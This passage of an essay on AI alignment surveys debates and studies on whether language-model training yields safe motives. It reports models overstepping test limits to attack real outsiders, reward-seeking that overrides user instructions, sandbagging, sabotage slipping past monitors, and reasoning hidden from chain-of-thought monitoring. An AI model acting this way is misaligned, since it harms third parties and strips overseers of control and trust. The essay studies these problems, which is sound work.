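Soares and Christiano discussed a similar question in 2022. Christiano had argued that imperfect imitations of people would do useful work, and behave decently, before any AI was dangerous. Soares agreed that an AI can learn a pretty good concept of what we want fairly easily. But he expected that concept to be closer to what we think we want than to what we would want if we were more like the people we wish we were.

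He also didn't think good behaviour in a weak AI was much evidence of how a strong one would behave. Evolution gave chimpanzees drives, such as the one for sex, that led to offspring in the forest. Someone watching them might wrongly conclude that they want to pass on as many of their genes as possible. But when a related species became clever enough, it invented contraception, which let it satisfy the drive for sex without having offspring. In the same way, an AI might behave well until it became capable enough for its actual drives to lead to different behaviour.

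Soares made a similar point about ability. However good an image classifier is, nobody expects it to recognise a screenshot of the code for a safe superintelligence, though that too is technically a classification task. Some thinking is hard enough that any system able to do it is already dangerous, and he put the consequences of a large engineering project in that class, well beyond what GPT-3 could explain. (He made a prediction about programming on this basis, which belongs with the question of how long the study period lasts.)

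His position was hard to test, and Christiano complained that nothing seemed to count against it "until the end of days". Soares conceded that he lost a few points each day to people who had predicted steady progress, but said his own view had been too vague about the route for any single step to count much against it. A view that implies so little about the near future can't gain much support from it either. Someone on MIRI's side also recalled predicting, in late 2021 or early 2022, that ethical questions would be no harder for language models than any others. By then GPT-3 had been out for more than a year, so this doesn't show what anyone at MIRI would have predicted in 2007.

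Yudkowsky and Soares restated the case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A page on the book's website, *If AIs are trained on human data*, addresses whether such training makes AIs more likely to care about human concepts. Its answer is "Yes, but this doesn't help much." The page compares the improvement to asking a million monkeys at typewriters for only the first act of *Hamlet*, with typos corrected, instead of the works of Shakespeare. Their chances would be astronomically better but still hopeless.

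The arithmetic supports this. On a keyboard with 27 keys, the chance of typing a given 20-character phrase at random is 1 in 27²⁰. Cutting the phrase to ten characters makes success about 200 trillion times more likely, but the chance is still only about 1 in 200 trillion.

According to *If AIs are trained on human data*, an AI's behaviour comes from complicated machinery. Human-like concepts may be part of that machinery, and a few drives loosely related to them might even survive the growth to superintelligence. But those drives would be related to the concepts in the wrong way, and caring in exactly the right way is a narrow target. The page cites AIs that seem to put effort into keeping psychotic people psychotic, even though such AIs have presumably read a great deal about kindness.

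However, the monkey analogy shows only that a large improvement can still be too small, not that this one is. That depends partly on how closely training resembles random typing, and the resemblance seems limited, since a language model can recite a good deal of *Hamlet*. It also depends on how narrow the target is.

### How good do an AI's motives need to be?

Joe Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), written shortly before he started a job at Anthropic, is about how wide the range of safe AI motivations is. He thinks the book's argument is roughly that current methods produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives, that the world such an AI would most like is worthless by human standards, and that a superintelligence can get that world.

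Carlsmith has doubts about the first step. Natural selection couldn't have given our ancestors a direct desire for genetic fitness, because until recently nobody had the concept. Language models acquire concepts like honesty and helpfulness very early in training. A model could have these concepts without being motivated by them, but a concept that is there from the start is more likely to become part of what motivates it. This is a good reply to the chimpanzee argument, and it is the clearest benefit of learning language first that anyone in the debate has found. But the same reasoning applies equally to the concept of pleasing a supervisor.

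He also thinks pessimists count evidence selectively. If the bizarre behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot was a reason to think alignment is hard, then the rarity of such episodes since should be a reason to think it is easier.

In his main reply, Carlsmith grants that an AI's drives may well be strange. He argues that motives need to be nearly perfect in an AI that will optimise the whole future with nobody able to stop it, but he doesn't want to build one. He wants an AI that follows instructions and refuses to go rogue, meaning that it doesn't seize power, resist being shut down or otherwise escape control. That takes motives about actions rather than outcomes. An honest person won't tell a lie today even if the truth will lead them to tell five lies next week, because they aren't trying to minimise the number of lies in the world. Somebody whose idea of lying differs slightly from yours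 can still be safe to work with.

Carlsmith thinks an AI's decision to go rogue depends on how much it wants the power, how content it is without it, how much it fears failing, and how averse it is to the act itself. As a rough way of combining these, suppose it goes rogue when

p × G > (1 − p) × F + I

where p is its chance of success, G is what it would gain compared with behaving well, F is what it would lose by failing, and I is its aversion to the act. Let G and F be 10 and I be 3. At p = 0.5 the left side is 5 and the right side is 8, so the AI behaves. At p = 0.9 the left side is 9 and the right side is 4, so it doesn't. Carlsmith's complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares assume p is always close to 1, so that any ambition at all is enough.

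For AIs somewhat more capable than today's, I think he wins that argument. But by the same formula, the reply weakens as an AI becomes more capable, because p rises and the fear of failure stops mattering, until only its aversion, I, restrains it. That aversion also has to cover every route to power. If it covers only most of them, a determined AI will find one that it doesn't cover, as the genie did whenever you added a condition to your wish.

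Carlsmith compares strange but safe AIs to image classifiers, which do well enough on the photographs people actually give them, even though doctored pictures that no person would misread can fool them. But people found those doctored pictures by searching for them. An AI with a difficult long-term goal also searches for ways to achieve it, and may find actions that it wrongly judges to be ethical.

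He concedes a lot of this. His argument doesn't solve the problem of an AI that only pretends to be aligned, or guarantee that an AI will still behave well the first time it has a real chance to take control. Strange motives make both harder to predict. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on the scruples of alien AIs that are smarter than us. He wants less capable AIs to be safe enough to help find something better to rely on.

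### A model that knew better

Carlsmith noted in 2025 that when AIs misbehaved, they usually did so for reasons people could understand, such as finishing the task. The best-studied case came the following year and bears directly on whether knowing human concepts leads an AI to care about them.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking abilities of Mythos 5, a Claude model, by having it attack a simulated network. AISI (2026) reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that the model also tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. No real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the limits of the test in nine of 43 runs, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off.

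During the incident, Mythos 5 described its target, the maintainer of a software project, as part of the simulation. That might have been an honest mistake. In four other incidents that Anthropic examined, evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it. An AI with good values can still do harm if misinformed.

To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident offline. On long tasks, a model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then either let the model continue the task while a program faked the results of its actions, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits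 of the test.

After about four insertions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. After 16, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked anyway in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models they tested often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

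So the model had the concept and could apply it, but applying it in an answer didn't reliably stop the attack. A commenter in the 2022 discussion had expected models that imitate people to behave similarly, saying that lying is wrong and also lying.

Mythos 5 may have cared to some extent. Järviniemi and colleagues think it used something like motivated reasoning. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such a file. It made more of these bad inferences than less capable Claude models did, and the ones the researchers identified all favoured carrying on. Someone who didn't mind stealing would have no need to persuade himself that a wallet was abandoned. However, most of the models that attacked did so in many runs without mentioning possible harm.

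The researchers then wrote 100 new simulated scenarios, to see how often eight models would attack outsiders and why they stopped when they did.

| Model | Runs in which it attempted the full attack | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of bounds |
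| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 has a perfect score mostly because it couldn't see how to carry out the attack, so the score offers little reassurance about its successors. The later Claude models look much more like what Carlsmith hopes for, since they considered the attack and rejected it because it was an attack. But they also suspected a test of their alignment much more readily than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models have better motives or are better at noticing when someone is checking. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated.

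All of this evidence comes from hacking exercises, in which the models were supposed to attack things, and it relies heavily on what the models wrote about their own reasoning. It is still strong evidence against inferring from a model's good answers that it is safe to run unsupervised. It is weaker evidence that training gives AIs alien drives, because the most likely motive here was a wish to finish the assignment, which any employee would recognise.

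The replays also suggest a better answer to Bensinger than the ones he got in 2023. If a model gives the right verdict when asked separately, developers could put the question to a separate copy before every risky action and block the action if the copy rejects it. This would work even if the copy didn't care about anything. But the further Mythos 5 had got with the task, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated, and Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed a similar incident because the model's reasoning made its conduct look acceptable. The copy would therefore have to see the evidence without the original's justifications. Developers would also need to be able to stop the original when the copy rejected an action, which Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect to be possible with a superintelligence.

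## The case that later systems will leave human language behind

Most safety methods that use language models will work only while advanced AI still resembles a language model. That could change in three ways. Somebody could invent a more powerful kind of AI that doesn't learn by imitating people. Developers could keep language models but train them so heavily on results that imitation no longer explains what they do. Or models could reason internally instead of writing their reasoning out.

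### A different kind of AI

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, expects the biggest break from language models. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that they will never become superintelligent, whatever developers add to them. He thinks somebody will discover a different learning algorithm, similar to the brain's, and that superintelligence will follow very soon.

His main evidence is the human brain. People have invented farming, computers and rockets with a brain whose design fits into a small genome and isn't very different from a chimpanzee's. That brain didn't evolve to do any of those things. He concludes that there must be a fairly simple way of learning that people can use to work out almost anything, which neuroscientists haven't yet identified.

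Pretraining directly turns the words a language model observes into words it writes. Byrnes points out that people don't learn to act this way. If you see Ahmed queueing for ice cream, you learn that queueing leads to ice cream, but you won't join the queue unless you want some, or want to be like Ahmed. A brain-like AI would likewise treat everything people say and do as information, and use it to get whatever its rewards had taught it to want.

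Such an AI could still learn to talk, but its kind words would be much weaker evidence of kindness. People who write kindly usually aren't preparing to betray someone, and a language model that imitates them mostly picks up both the kind words and the behavior that goes with them. An AI that has only learned what kindness achieves can use the same words while preparing a betrayal. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes writes that if a future AI of this kind seems nice, we should be almost certain that it is pretending, unless somebody has invented better alignment techniques by then.

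Byrnes also thinks researchers would have almost no time to study a brain-like AI before it became superintelligent. By imitating people, a language model quickly reaches their level, and then progress gets harder. A brain-like AI would have to work everything out for itself, as AlphaZero did. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human player took a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that level took very little more. Byrnes guesses that going from the first impressive brain-like AI to superintelligence would take at most two years and 30 person-years of research. He says *AI 2027*, a scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence, puts the same step at millions of person-years. He also guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level system, so tens of thousands of people could do it.

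If Byrnes is right, most of what researchers learn by probing Claude or GPT is about a different kind of system from the one that will become superintelligent. But the brain shows only that the kind of algorithm he describes exists, not that anyone will find it before language models do the same work in a clumsier way, or that the last steps of developing it will be quick.

Critics object that somebody would already have found anything so profitable. Byrnes replies that people took a very long time to put wheels on suitcases, and that in 2025 the Riemann hypothesis was still unproved despite a million-dollar prize. The second example is now weaker, because in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with the help of Claude, the kind of AI Byrnes had expected to remain a research aid comparable to Google. However, the proof doesn't show whether an AI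 could pass his test for real general intelligence, which was to found a company and build it up to a billion dollars a year without human help.

Language models might even discover the brain-like algorithm. Byrnes isn't sure this matters to him, because the problem he is concerned with starts once the algorithm exists. But it affects the value of the study period, since people would then face the new AI with help from capable systems they had studied for years. Byrnes doubts that these systems could supervise it. If an AI has spent six months building up a company, a weaker AI can't judge one of its decisions without learning most of what the stronger AI has learned, and that learning might change the weaker AI's own aims.

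### What training on results does to imitation

Even if nothing replaces language models, imitation may come to matter less in them. In 2025 Byrnes attributed 99% of their skilled behaviour to imitation and 1% to later training. He illustrated this with rough, partly invented figures for a difficult mathematical proof. A network of random numbers would produce the proof with probability 10⁻⁵⁰. Pretraining raises that to 0.1%, training on human preferences to 1%, and reinforcement learning on checkable problems to 30%. If each doubling of the probability counts as one bit, pretraining contributes about 156 bits and everything after it about 8. Pretraining's share is then nearer 95% than 99%, which is still most of the total.

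This is only limited reassurance, because eight bits are enough to pick one pattern of behaviour out of about 250, and a model trained on many novels and court reports can imitate many liars.

Byrnes worries about this kind of selection. He divides a pretrained model's behaviour into niceness that would last, niceness that would turn into betrayal given the chance, and incoherent or grumpy behaviour. Suppose the shares are 60%, 3% and 37%. Training on human approval removes most of the incoherent and grumpy behaviour. The two kinds of niceness look the same to the people judging, so both grow, to about 95% and 5%. Training on results then rewards whatever gets the task done. Byrnes expects this to favour the treacherous kind, partly because users had reported that reasoning models lied and cheated more than earlier ones. Nobody has measured these shares, and he presents the picture as an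 oversimplified sketch.

Developers can slow the drift away from human text. When they train on human preferences, they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, so that the model maximises the average of

reward − β · log( P_new(x) / P_old(x) )

where x is a reply and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution makes P_new(x) proportional to P_old(x) · e^(reward/β). Suppose the pretrained model is 1,000 times less likely to write a strange solution than a human-looking one, but the strange one earns one more point. With β at 0.5, the strange solution stays about 135 times rarer. With β at 0.1, it becomes about 22 times more common than the human-looking one. A strong penalty keeps a model human-like, but it also holds the model back from solutions that are better than anything a person would write, and those are the ones developers most want.

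The best evidence about how this training affects a model's motives comes from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied whether o3 had learned to do what its developers intended or what its grader, the automated process that scores its attempts, would reward. Ordinary tests can't distinguish the two when the grader rewards what the developers intend.

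The team from Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of o3 without safety training from different stages of one training run and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. They trained the other on documents with the two preferences swapped. Then they gave both copies a coding task in which the model had to choose between keeping an explicit promise and finishing the task.

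| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late version followed the grader over OpenAI's leaders in both cases. It broke the promise nearly 87% of the time before reading any of the documents, so it seems to have acted from the start as if finishing was what mattered.

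To test whether the late version had just become more responsive to whatever it read, Højmark and colleagues also set other authorities against each other on harmless matters of coding style, such as whether to use double quotes. Across 14 coding evaluations, the grader's influence tended to grow during the run, while the balance between the other authorities changed little. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. Safety training might undo some of this, but Højmark and colleagues doubt that standard methods will be enough.

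This behaviour requires only a human concept familiar to students, what the person marking the work wants to see, and the o3 versions often wrote it out in plain English. In one transcript, the user asked for an odd number, but the model wrote that a grader rewarded even numbers and that it would ignore the user. Here training on results caused the problem MIRI's side predicted by changing which human concept guided the model's behaviour, but the concept was still readable.

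### How a habit spreads without a reward

Training can also spread a habit that the grader never rewards. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection:

change in the trait's average = Cov(w, z) / average of w

Here z is 1 if an attempt shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the factor by which training multiplies the attempt's probability. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if attempts with the trait tend to do better. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts use a private shorthand, and those attempts succeed 60% of the time while the others succeed 50%. If each round of training gives successful attempts twice the weight of failures, the shorthand appears in 21% of attempts after one round. If the success rates stay the same, it appears in 32% after ten rounds and 86% after fifty, even though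 the grader never checks for it.

In the simplest experiment in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, the reward depended only on the quality of an action, and the trait was merely correlated with quality. The trait became more common when it was correlated with high quality and less common when it was correlated with low quality, closely matching the equation. If no attempt showed the trait, it couldn't spread. So a model that begins with only human ways of reasoning should have trouble moving to entirely different ones in a single step, though small departures can accumulate.

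In December 2026 van der Weij and colleagues, from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, a mathematical framework for how traits spread. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. If 10,000 rounds of training are spread evenly over 1,000 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind gets ten rounds of practice, while the habit of working out what the grader rewards can get all 10,000. *Physics of RL* describes a toy model with the same tendency, in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still become dominant if the training is varied enough.

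This is awkward for developers, because variety is also their usual remedy when a model learns the wrong lesson. But wanting to help the user also works in many environments. Which habit prevails presumably depends on how common each was at the start and how often the grader makes mistakes that reward-seeking can exploit.

### Reasoning without words

A model could keep human-like concepts and good motives and still become much harder to study if it stopped writing down its reasoning. Developers have a reason to allow this, because words carry much less information than the model's internal representations. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its choice of one token conveys at most log₂(100,000) bits, or about 17. The internal representation behind that choice might be a list of 10,000 16-bit numbers, or 160,000 bits, nearly 10,000 times as much. Much of that is probably redundant,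 but some of what the word leaves out matters. If the model writes "Paris", for example, the word doesn't show whether the model was nearly certain or almost wrote "Lyon".

*Neuralese Recurrence* (Langtree, 2026) describes the proposal to feed a model's whole internal state back into it without first turning that state into a word. "Neuralese" is a nickname for information in a network's internal numbers. Reasoning doesn't seem to need words in principle, since people with severe aphasia, who have lost much of their language, can still do arithmetic and play chess.

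Current models need words for long reasoning because their layers run in order, from bottom to top. When a model processes a new token, a middle layer can use what the layers below it computed for earlier tokens, but not what the layers above it computed. A result from the top layer can get back to the bottom only if the model writes it as a token and reads it in again. If each layer counts as one step, a model with 100 layers can take at most 100 steps in a row before it has to write a token. If it writes 1,000 tokens, it can take up to 100,000 steps.

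A looped design, also called recurrent depth, can loosen this limit by passing the model's representations through the same layers several times before it writes each token. Four passes through 100 layers allow 400 steps per token, and the model still produces text. Feeding the internal state back into the model in place of words would remove the limit.

This worry stopped being purely theoretical in September 2026, when The Information reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model with a new design that could make its reasoning harder to monitor (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, said that if this was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, identified the reported technique as recurrent depth.

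Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, was less alarmed. According to Sify, he noted that looping has appeared in research for years and that nobody had publicly confirmed that it made Astra harder to monitor. His caution is partly justified, because a looped model still has to use words for any computation too long to fit between them. But each extra pass through the loop lets the model finish more tasks without writing anything useful to a monitor.

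### How readable the reasoning is

Safety researchers wanted readable reasoning before language models were known for it. In November 2021, MIRI (2021) announced the Visible Thoughts Project to test whether training a language model to produce its thoughts along with its output would make it easier to understand. MIRI asked writers to narrate a text adventure game and write down the thinking behind each passage. In one sample, a student at a magical academy hears a shout. The narrator's thoughts record that it came from Morven, an aggressive Fire mage who has just found a zombie, and that the student's roommate recognises the voice but doesn't know about the zombie.

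MIRI offered $20,000 for each of the first ten stories and $1 million for a hundred more. Each story was to have about 1,000 steps and 300,000 words, most of them thoughts. MIRI planned to retrain a model such as GPT-3 on the stories, then test whether an untrained reader could use the thoughts to predict the plot and whether changing a thought would change the story. Nate Soares wrote that he didn't have much hope for alignment plans that relied on readable thoughts, but that he and Yudkowsky wanted evidence.

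MIRI closed the project in May 2024. Harlan (2024) recalled in *MIRI's May 2024 Newsletter* that it had seemed relatively promising but still a longshot. By then, other researchers had found that models would reason in text if simply asked to, and that this improved their answers. OpenAI's o1 then learned to write long chains of thought through reinforcement learning. Developers therefore got readable reasoning mainly because it made models more capable, and they will have the same reason to drop it if wordless reasoning works better.

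In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., July 2025), some 40 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere urged developers to preserve this advantage. They proposed that an automated monitor read a model's reasoning and flag anything suspicious, so that developers could block the action or investigate it. They argued that this could work because models have to reason in text on hard tasks, which take more steps than they can hold internally, and often do so on easier tasks too. Models that were about to cheat had written things like "Let's hack".

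The second reason is much less dependable. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, tested it by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, it had presumably used the hint. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. But a model can follow a hint without writing anything down, so the test shows that models often leave things out when they can. It doesn't show that they could hide the planning for a complicated crime.

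Korbak and colleagues warned that monitoring a model's written reasoning was fragile even on hard tasks. In earlier experiments, some models rewarded for results drifted from readable English. If developers reward reasoning that looks good, they may teach the model to make its reasoning look good rather than show how it reached its answer. Rewarding good-looking answers might have the same effect, because the same network produces the reasoning and the answers. New designs might also let models reason at length without writing any text.

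Researchers have since tried to turn readability into a number. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses a measure from a 2025 study by Guan and colleagues at OpenAI. The researchers change something in a model's input, such as adding a hint, and see whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the change affected the answer. The score is

(share of real cases the monitor catches) × (share of innocent cases it leaves alone)

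A monitor that catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 20% of innocent ones scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero. The study leaves out any change that altered the model's output less than 5% of the time, since there would be little for a monitor to find.

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) adjusts a monitor's score for the possibility that a model didn't need a hint to pass. Suppose a model passes 30 out of 100 tests without a hint and 80 with one. At least 50 of the 80 passes, or 62.5%, are due to the hint. It would be unfair to expect a monitor to flag all 80, so one that attributes half of them to the hint scores 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8.

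Measurements of OpenAI's newest models are discouraging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its chain of thought, and less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without getting caught, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes Astra's system card, the safety report OpenAI published with the model, as calling the overall decline in monitorability "substantial". The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, found that the model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning in some tests.

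These tests mostly measure what Astra can do when someone asks it to hide. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also found that Astra could avoid flags more easily, which makes the lower count less reassuring.

### Pachocki's "An Alien Mind"

Three days after Astra's release, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, who co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, published *An Alien Mind*, an essay about what was going wrong. He thinks AI intelligence comes from a process so different from ours that we can't assume an AI will extend human principles to new situations as a person would. Nobody has a satisfactory theory that predicts how it will extend them, so developers have to watch what models do. He writes that OpenAI's main bet for doing this has been the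 chain of thought.

The bet depends on developers not rewarding or penalizing the model for what its reasoning says. If they score only the outcome, the model gains nothing in training by hiding a bad motive in its reasoning. Pachocki says OpenAI hid o1-preview's chain of thought from users mainly for this reason. If everyone could see the reasoning, OpenAI would face pressure to make it look respectable.

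Pachocki gives three reasons why OpenAI can rely less and less on monitoring its models' written reasoning. Models now mix their private reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and software tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Finally, better pretraining has made them much smarter even when they write no reasoning, so unwritten reasoning can increase without a new design.

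He also describes how training on results might corrupt good values without replacing them. Developers can use pretraining to give a model generally decent thoughts at first. If they then train it hard enough on very difficult objectives, it may learn to bend those thoughts to permit whatever achieves the goal. Pachocki thinks recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model probably showed this, which fits the motivated reasoning that researchers found in Mythos 5. The reasoning would still be in English, but a monitor that took it at face value would miss the problem.

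Pachocki thinks the decline may not be permanent. He hopes to learn which training objectives damage readability, and to train monitors that can read a network's internal numbers directly as well as its text. But he concludes that no AI company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Although he has an interest in presenting OpenAI as careful, he gains little by admitting that its main method of oversight is getting weaker.

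### What might survive

Text will probably remain useful for long tasks. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites evidence that when a task is hard enough, the chain of thought becomes a necessary part of the computation, so the model has to reveal its reasoning. This still seemed to hold for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI found no sign that it hid reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and Axios reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that the company said the model still seemed to struggle to conceal the reasoning that complex tasks need. A model would presumably need a lot of such reasoning to secretly copy itself to another company's servers and avoid discovery for months.

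This protection shrinks, however, as models learn to do more reasoning without writing it down, and some harmful acts require little reasoning anyway. Long projects also produce notes and messages that people and other AIs must be able to read, so models will still write some human language however they reason internally. But developers will supervise much of that writing, and a model may learn to be as guarded in it as an employee is in an email the boss might see.

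Developers can also choose to keep reasoning readable. Korbak and colleagues asked them to publish monitorability scores, weigh those scores before adopting a new design, and consider returning to an earlier version of a model if its reasoning became harder to follow during training. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) argues that developers can improve readability through further training, and *Monitorability as a Free Gift* argues that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks can improve it without anyone trying to. A model deliberately trained for readability may, however, learn to satisfy the measure and leave out whatever the measure doesn't catch.

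If wordless reasoning made models much cheaper or more capable, a developer that refused to use it would fall behind those that used it. This is probably why Pachocki wants outside auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce common safety standards. OpenAI says that preserving readable reasoning is a core goal of its research, but it could change that goal.

Even if a model's reasoning moves out of readable text and into its internal numbers, the model would probably still have learned concepts like "promise" and "lie" from human text. Training on results can only strengthen habits that already appear in some of the model's attempts, so many of its concepts and habits would still come from people. Researchers could look for those concepts with probes, provided the concepts stay human-like as models become more capable. Byrnes's brain-like AI offers less hope of this. Although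 it might learn what we mean by a promise from watching and reading us, it would not have started by imitating people who keep their promises.

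## Studying a capable system that cannot talk

Byrnes expects the first superintelligence to learn in a way that is closer to AlphaZero's than to a language model's. Researchers have spent years trying to understand AlphaZero, so their results give some idea of how hard it is to study a capable AI that can't talk.

DeepMind built AlphaZero to play the board games chess, Go and shogi. It started with the rules and a neural network with random weights, and it learned by playing against itself, without any human games. It went on to beat top human players and the chess programs that had already surpassed them. AlphaZero can't explain its moves, which is why Christiano mentioned it as evidence the pessimists could use.

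AlphaZero consists of a neural network and a search procedure. For a given position, the network assigns each possible move a probability and estimates who will win. The search tries out promising sequences of moves and uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions. Training then pushes the network's probabilities towards the moves the search explored most, and its estimates towards the results of the games.

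### Human chess concepts in a network that never saw a human game

Researchers had found human-like concepts in other neural networks, but those networks had learned from human text or from pictures labelled by people, so they might have picked up the concepts from us. AlphaZero couldn't have, so McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) used it to test whether a network can develop such concepts on its own, in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*. Their team included Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion.

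To look for a concept in AlphaZero, the researchers needed a definition that a computer could apply. "Bishop pair" is easy to define. Its value is 1 if the player to move has bishops on both light and dark squares, and 0 otherwise. For vaguer ideas such as king safety, they borrowed formulas from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and they wrote another 116 definitions themselves. They took positions from 100,000 recorded human games, calculated each concept's value in those positions, and trained probes to predict the values from AlphaZero's internal numbers. Each of the network's 20 layers produces 16,384 of these numbers, and the training penalised probes that relied on many of them.

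For concepts measured on a scale, the score of a probe was

r² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error from always guessing the average)

on 30,000 positions it hadn't seen. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. In the study's longer preprint, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, report a score above 0.75 for Stockfish's overall judgement of who is ahead. Probes did much worse on untrained networks and on the raw position, so most of that score came from what AlphaZero had learned.

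The researchers repeated this at every layer for many versions of the network saved during training. For many concepts, the scores stayed low until about step 32,000 of the million training steps, then rose sharply. In a trained network, they usually climbed through the early layers and levelled off by about the tenth. AlphaZero learned what the pieces are worth first, mostly between 10,000 and 30,000 steps, and its final values were close to those in chess books. King safety and mobility began to matter later. It discovered the standard openings between about 25,000 and 60,000 steps.

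Before he saw any of these results, Kramnik compared games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. He thought the version at 16,000 steps had only a crude idea of what pieces are worth, while the one at 32,000 had a solid one. He thought the version at 64,000 was stronger mainly because it understood king safety better. His account fits the probe results well, and it is based on how AlphaZero played, which probes can't show.

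### What stayed unexplained

The probes failed on some concepts, many of them about pawns. Stockfish's measure of threats also became harder to read from the network as AlphaZero got stronger. McGrath and colleagues then tried a method that needs no list of concepts and breaks each layer's numbers into 36 recurring patterns. A few were recognisable, such as a count of how many enemy pieces could move to each square, but the researchers couldn't explain most of the patterns in the later layers. Those layers are closest to the choice of move, so a safety researcher would want to read them most.

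*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found a similar decline in a different chess network, a grandmaster-level model with 270 million parameters. The researchers could read concepts such as control of the centre from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from deeper layers with only 50–65%. They describe the deeper representations as alien. That may be right, but accuracy could also fall because the network uses a human concept early on and then discards it, or stores it in a form that a simple probe can't read.

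Even a high score can mislead, because the probe may be detecting something that merely accompanies the concept. The usual remedy is to change the concept while keeping everything else the same, but chess concepts are hard to change one at a time. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that shields its own king from attack. Moving the queen to safety exposes the king to check, so two concepts change at once.

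In 12 of the positions where the probe for Stockfish's overall score was furthest off, it rated White's chances higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore such a capture because its search will soon find it, whereas AlphaZero's network seems to look a little way ahead on its own. The researchers couldn't ask AlphaZero why it disagreed with Stockfish, so they had to study the positions to find what they had in common.

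Knowing a system's concepts also doesn't tell you what it will choose. When the researchers retrained AlphaZero from a different random start, the same concepts developed in much the same way. But in the Ruy Lopez, a common chess opening, two of four training runs gave one reply a probability of about 90%, while the other two strongly favored a different one. Experts consider the two replies about equally good, so the difference didn't matter. It would be more worrying if two versions of a powerful AI had the same concept of a promise but only one kept its promises.

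### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to world champions

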